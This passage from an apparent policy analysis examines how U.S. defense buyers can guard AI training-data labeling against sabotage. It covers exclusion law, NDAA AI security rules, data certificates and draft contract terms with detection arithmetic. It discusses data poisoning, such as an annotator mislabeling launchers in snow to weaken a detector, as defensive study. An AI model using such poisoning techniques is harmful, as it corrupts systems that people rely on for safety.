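Under 10 U.S.C. 3252, the defense secretary or the head of a military service can also exclude a company from work on national security systems, or order a contractor to exclude a subcontractor. This requires a risk assessment, a written finding that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and notice to Congress. In 2026 the Pentagon used a related 2018 law to exclude Anthropic, which had refused to drop its contractual bans on using its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. A federal appeals court upheld the exclusion 2-1 on September 25, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). A judge in San Francisco had ruled for Anthropic in a parallel case that summer, as Vincent (2026) reported for DefenseScoop. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to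 rehear the case, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The company argues that the decision gives the secretary nearly unchecked power over contractors, even without evidence of "hostility or bad motive". On November 20, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably agree to a rehearing, but it appears not to have decided by early December. If the decision stands and reaches as far as Anthropic argues, a labeling vendor could lose its military work without any proof that someone had falsified a label.

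### The AI security rules that Congress ordered

New standard clauses may come from the U.S. Congress's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), part of the annual defense authorization act that became law on December 18, 2025. It orders DoD to write a security framework for the AI systems it acquires, then to amend the DFARS or take similar action to make contractors follow it. The framework must cover supply-chain risks, including data poisoning, and applies to the data used to develop a system as well as to the finished model.

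The wording on insiders covers risks "posed to and by the workforce of the Department of Defense", which leaves out a vendor's annotators, though DoD could still cover them under data poisoning. The resulting rules would bind companies that have an agreement with DoD to develop, deploy, store or host AI technology. That probably includes a labeling vendor with a direct contract, because training data counts as part of the technology. It would not include the vendor's subcontractors unless DoD required the vendor to pass the rules on to them.

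Congress also told DoD to give priority to the most capable AI systems and to weigh security against slower development. A launcher detector is not very capable by 2026 standards, so it might face lighter security requirements even though its mistakes could kill people. Section 1512 separately requires a security policy for all AI that DoD uses. That policy must also address data poisoning, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*.

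DoD owed Congress a status update on section 1513 by mid-June 2026, but the law sets no deadline for the framework, and no framework appears to be public as of early December. Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* notes that DoD is supposed to build the framework into CMMC, which is now under reform, so a long delay would not be surprising. A Senate bill that has not become law is more explicit about vendors. Its list of AI compromises includes insider threats and tampering with the data supply chain used to train a model.

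### Certificates that data is clean

NSA, CISA and partner security agencies advise data users to strongly consider requiring suppliers to provide a formal certificate that their systems are "free from known compromised data".

The word "known" makes this a weak promise. A vendor can sign it truthfully even if an annotator has secretly mislabeled 200 launchers, and so can a vendor that never checks its labels. A vendor that audits its work carefully is more likely to have something to disclose, so a buyer who treats a clean certificate as a mark of quality will tend to favor vendors that don't audit.

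The agencies suggest a stronger certificate for organizations that compile datasets, in which the signer states that the data contain "no malicious or inaccurate material" to the best of their ability. A labeling vendor could not honestly sign without that qualification, because every large dataset contains some wrong labels.

Certificates are more useful after someone has found a problem. A manager who alters labels and then certifies them has made a false statement to get paid. The False Claims Act covers reckless disregard of the truth as well as deliberate lies, but the government would still need evidence of what the manager knew or ignored, such as messages or edit logs.

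A buyer would learn more from a certificate of facts that it can check. Larkfield could certify which companies did the labeling, how many launchers it tested, how many were mislabeled, which batches it rejected, and every case in which it suspected tampering. The buyer could then repeat the launcher test and compare the results.

### Terms that a program could add

In later guidance on AI supply chains, Australia's cyber security agency, the NSA and other partners recommend identifying subcontractors, requiring suppliers to report incidents when they discover them, and writing security requirements into contracts, but they do not supply wording. The drafts below use plain language that a lawyer would need to tighten, with launchers as the sensitive class. The vendor would have to put the same terms in every subcontract.

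| Subject | Draft term | Could the buyer prove a breach? |
|---|---|---|
| Subcontractors | The vendor names every company that will handle the data and every city where people will label it. It gets written approval before changing either. | Usually, with access to payment records |
| Crowds | Nobody labels the data through a platform open to the public unless the buyer has approved that platform in writing. | If it finds its own images there |
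| Records | Each label comes with a code for the person who entered it, the time, the version of the labeling guide and all later changes. Nobody shares an account. | Easily if records are missing, less easily if they are false |
| Accuracy | The buyer checks 100 launchers from its own list. It rejects the delivery if more than ten have a wrong class or no box. | Yes |
| Audits and relabeling | The buyer may visit labeling sites and insert test images without notice. If a class fails, different people relabel it, and everything easily confused with it, at the vendor's expense. | Yes |
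| AI use | Nobody uses a model to draft or check labels unless the buyer has approved that model. The vendor marks every label that a model proposed. | Rarely |
| Ownership | The vendor gives 30 days' notice of any new investor, in itself or a subcontractor, with 5 percent of the shares, a board seat or a veto. It does the same for loans from foreign governments. | Once it learns of the change |
| Retraining | If launcher labels fail the accuracy test within two years of delivery, the vendor pays a fixed sum toward retraining the model. | Yes |

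### Subcontractors, crowds and owners

A vendor that secretly sends work elsewhere can disguise where its annotators log in, but it still has to pay them, so the buyer should have the right to see payroll and subcontract payments. The buyer can also check whether the vendor's stated workforce could have done the work. If Larkfield claimed that its 40 reviewers had labeled a million objects in a month, at 30 seconds each, they would have needed about 8,300 hours, but 40 people working 160 hours each have only 6,400. The gap would justify examining the accounts, though it would not prove that Larkfield had used an undisclosed subcontractor, since a model might have drafted the labels.

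The buyer can check for unapproved crowd work by opening worker accounts on large platforms and looking for its own images. If a subcontractor spread 100,000 tasks among 10,000 workers, each account would receive ten on average. If the buyer put a different hidden mark in each company's copy of the images, it could tell which company had leaked them. Finding the images this way is strong evidence, but the buyer can find them only on platforms it thinks to join.

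The clause also needs to define "crowd." Appen's Somali transcribers were freelancers who worked through a platform, but managers recruited them and returned poor work for correction. The draft covers only platforms open to the public, so a vendor could avoid it by inviting the same unknown people to a private platform. A tighter version would require approval for any annotator whose identity the vendor hasn't checked.

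Penalties have to account for undetected breaches. If a vendor can save $200,000 by using an unapproved crowd and has a one in ten chance of being caught, a penalty below $2 million still leaves cheating profitable on average. Raising the chance of detection to one in two lowers that figure to $400,000. For a small vendor that could not pay $2 million, better detection is the only realistic deterrent.

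Once the buyer has the share register, its dates make an unreported change of ownership easy to prove. Discovering the change is harder, especially if the company is private and abroad. Existing rules help only a little. DoD may not award contracts to Chinese military companies that operate in the United States, and contractors at every tier may not buy items on the US munitions list from such companies. Neither rule would require Larkfield to identify the unknown owners of 35 percent of its subcontractor. Larkfield may not know who they are, so the buyer should be able to end the subcontractor's work if nobody can identify them.

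### Records and hidden AI use

Missing records are the easiest breach to prove, because the buyer can see the gap on the day of delivery. False records are harder to prove, but account sharing can show up as unusually long hours of activity. If Larkfield's 300 annotators shared 180 accounts and each worked eight hours a day, the average account would be active for more than 13 hours a day.

A vendor could also rewrite its records after a problem emerges. The contract can require the vendor to send the buyer a hash of each day's records that evening, which would expose any later change. The vendor should keep the records for as long as the model is in use, since the 90 days in the safeguarding clause could run out before the model is trained. It can store annotators' names separately from their codes and reveal a name only when an audit finds a problem, which protects the privacy of people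 who have done nothing wrong.

Hidden AI use is much harder to prove, because an annotator can read a chatbot's answer on a phone and type it in. The buyer could test for it with ten images that a popular chatbot gets wrong in distinctive ways, such as calling a water tower a radar mast. If an honest annotator makes each of these mistakes one time in ten, the chance of making six or more is about one in 7,000, and the chance that any of 300 honest annotators does so is about 4 percent. The ten mistakes should be of different kinds, because otherwise someone who misunderstands water towers will appear to have used a chatbot.

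The trap misses anyone who uses a different chatbot or corrects its worst errors, and the vendor should talk to a worker with a suspicious score before dismissing them. Scale AI's lists of "mistakenly banned" contractors show how easily a vendor can accuse the wrong people. The contract should still include the term, because simply asking workers not to use language models reduced their use in the Prolific experiment. An approved model inside the labeling tool would also give annotators less reason to use another one secretly.

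### Accuracy, audits and relabeling

The accuracy term is the strongest of the eight because the buyer only has to show that the labels are wrong, not who entered them or why. A vendor that mislabels 5 percent of launchers would fail the draft test at most about 1 percent of the time, and one that mislabels 15 percent would pass less than 10 percent of the time.

The parties still need to agree on what counts as a wrong label. A vendor facing rejection will say that the buyer's experts misread a blurred image, and sometimes the vendor will be right. Images of launchers that the Army parked on a test range avoid this dispute because the correct label is already known. For other images, the contract could name an independent panel to settle disputes. It should also count "vehicle" as wrong when the labeling guide calls for "launcher", because annotators could otherwise protect their scores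 by choosing the vaguest class.

Any tolerance for honest mistakes also lets some sabotage through. If honest annotators mislabel 15 of 500 launchers and a saboteur mislabels another 25, the total error rate is 8 percent, and the delivery has a more than 80 percent chance of passing. If all 25 are launchers in snow, the model may perform noticeably worse in snow. A separate error limit for launchers in snow would help if the buyer has enough examples.

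Audit rights are easy to enforce against the vendor, since everyone can see whether it let the auditors in. But a foreign subcontractor may refuse an audit, or local law may restrict visits by a foreign government. The contract should therefore treat any refusal as a breach by the vendor, whatever the reason, and let the buyer stop sending data to that site. Relabeling has to include the objects labeled "truck" and be done by different people, because the person who caused the failure may otherwise repeat it.

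### Paying for retraining

Wrong labels can cost the buyer far more than the labeling did, because it may have to retrain the model, test it again and withdraw it from units that already use it. To recover its actual losses, the buyer would have to prove that the labels caused the model's failure. The best evidence would come from training the model several times on the original labels and several times on corrected ones, changing nothing else. For example, if only the models trained on corrected labels recognize launchers in snow, the original labels very probably caused the failure. This experiment is affordable for a small detector but might cost millions of dollars for a large language model.

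A fixed sum avoids that dispute, because the buyer needs to prove only that the labels failed the test. US courts generally enforce such sums if they are a reasonable estimate of the likely loss and not a punishment. The vendor must also be able to pay the sum. If it is too high, careful vendors will decline to bid or charge more to cover the risk.

Liability can also discourage a vendor from reporting sabotage by its own employee, because telling the buyer would bring a large bill. The Department of War faced a similar problem with cyber incidents, and its rules forbid officials to treat a reported incident, by itself, as evidence of inadequate security. A labeling contract could go further and cut what the vendor owes for retraining by, say, three quarters if it reports the false labels before the buyer finds them.

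Collecting the money may also be difficult, particularly from a small company abroad. The buyer can instead withhold a tenth of the price until the model passes its operational tests, so that the buyer already has the money if the labels turn out to be wrong.
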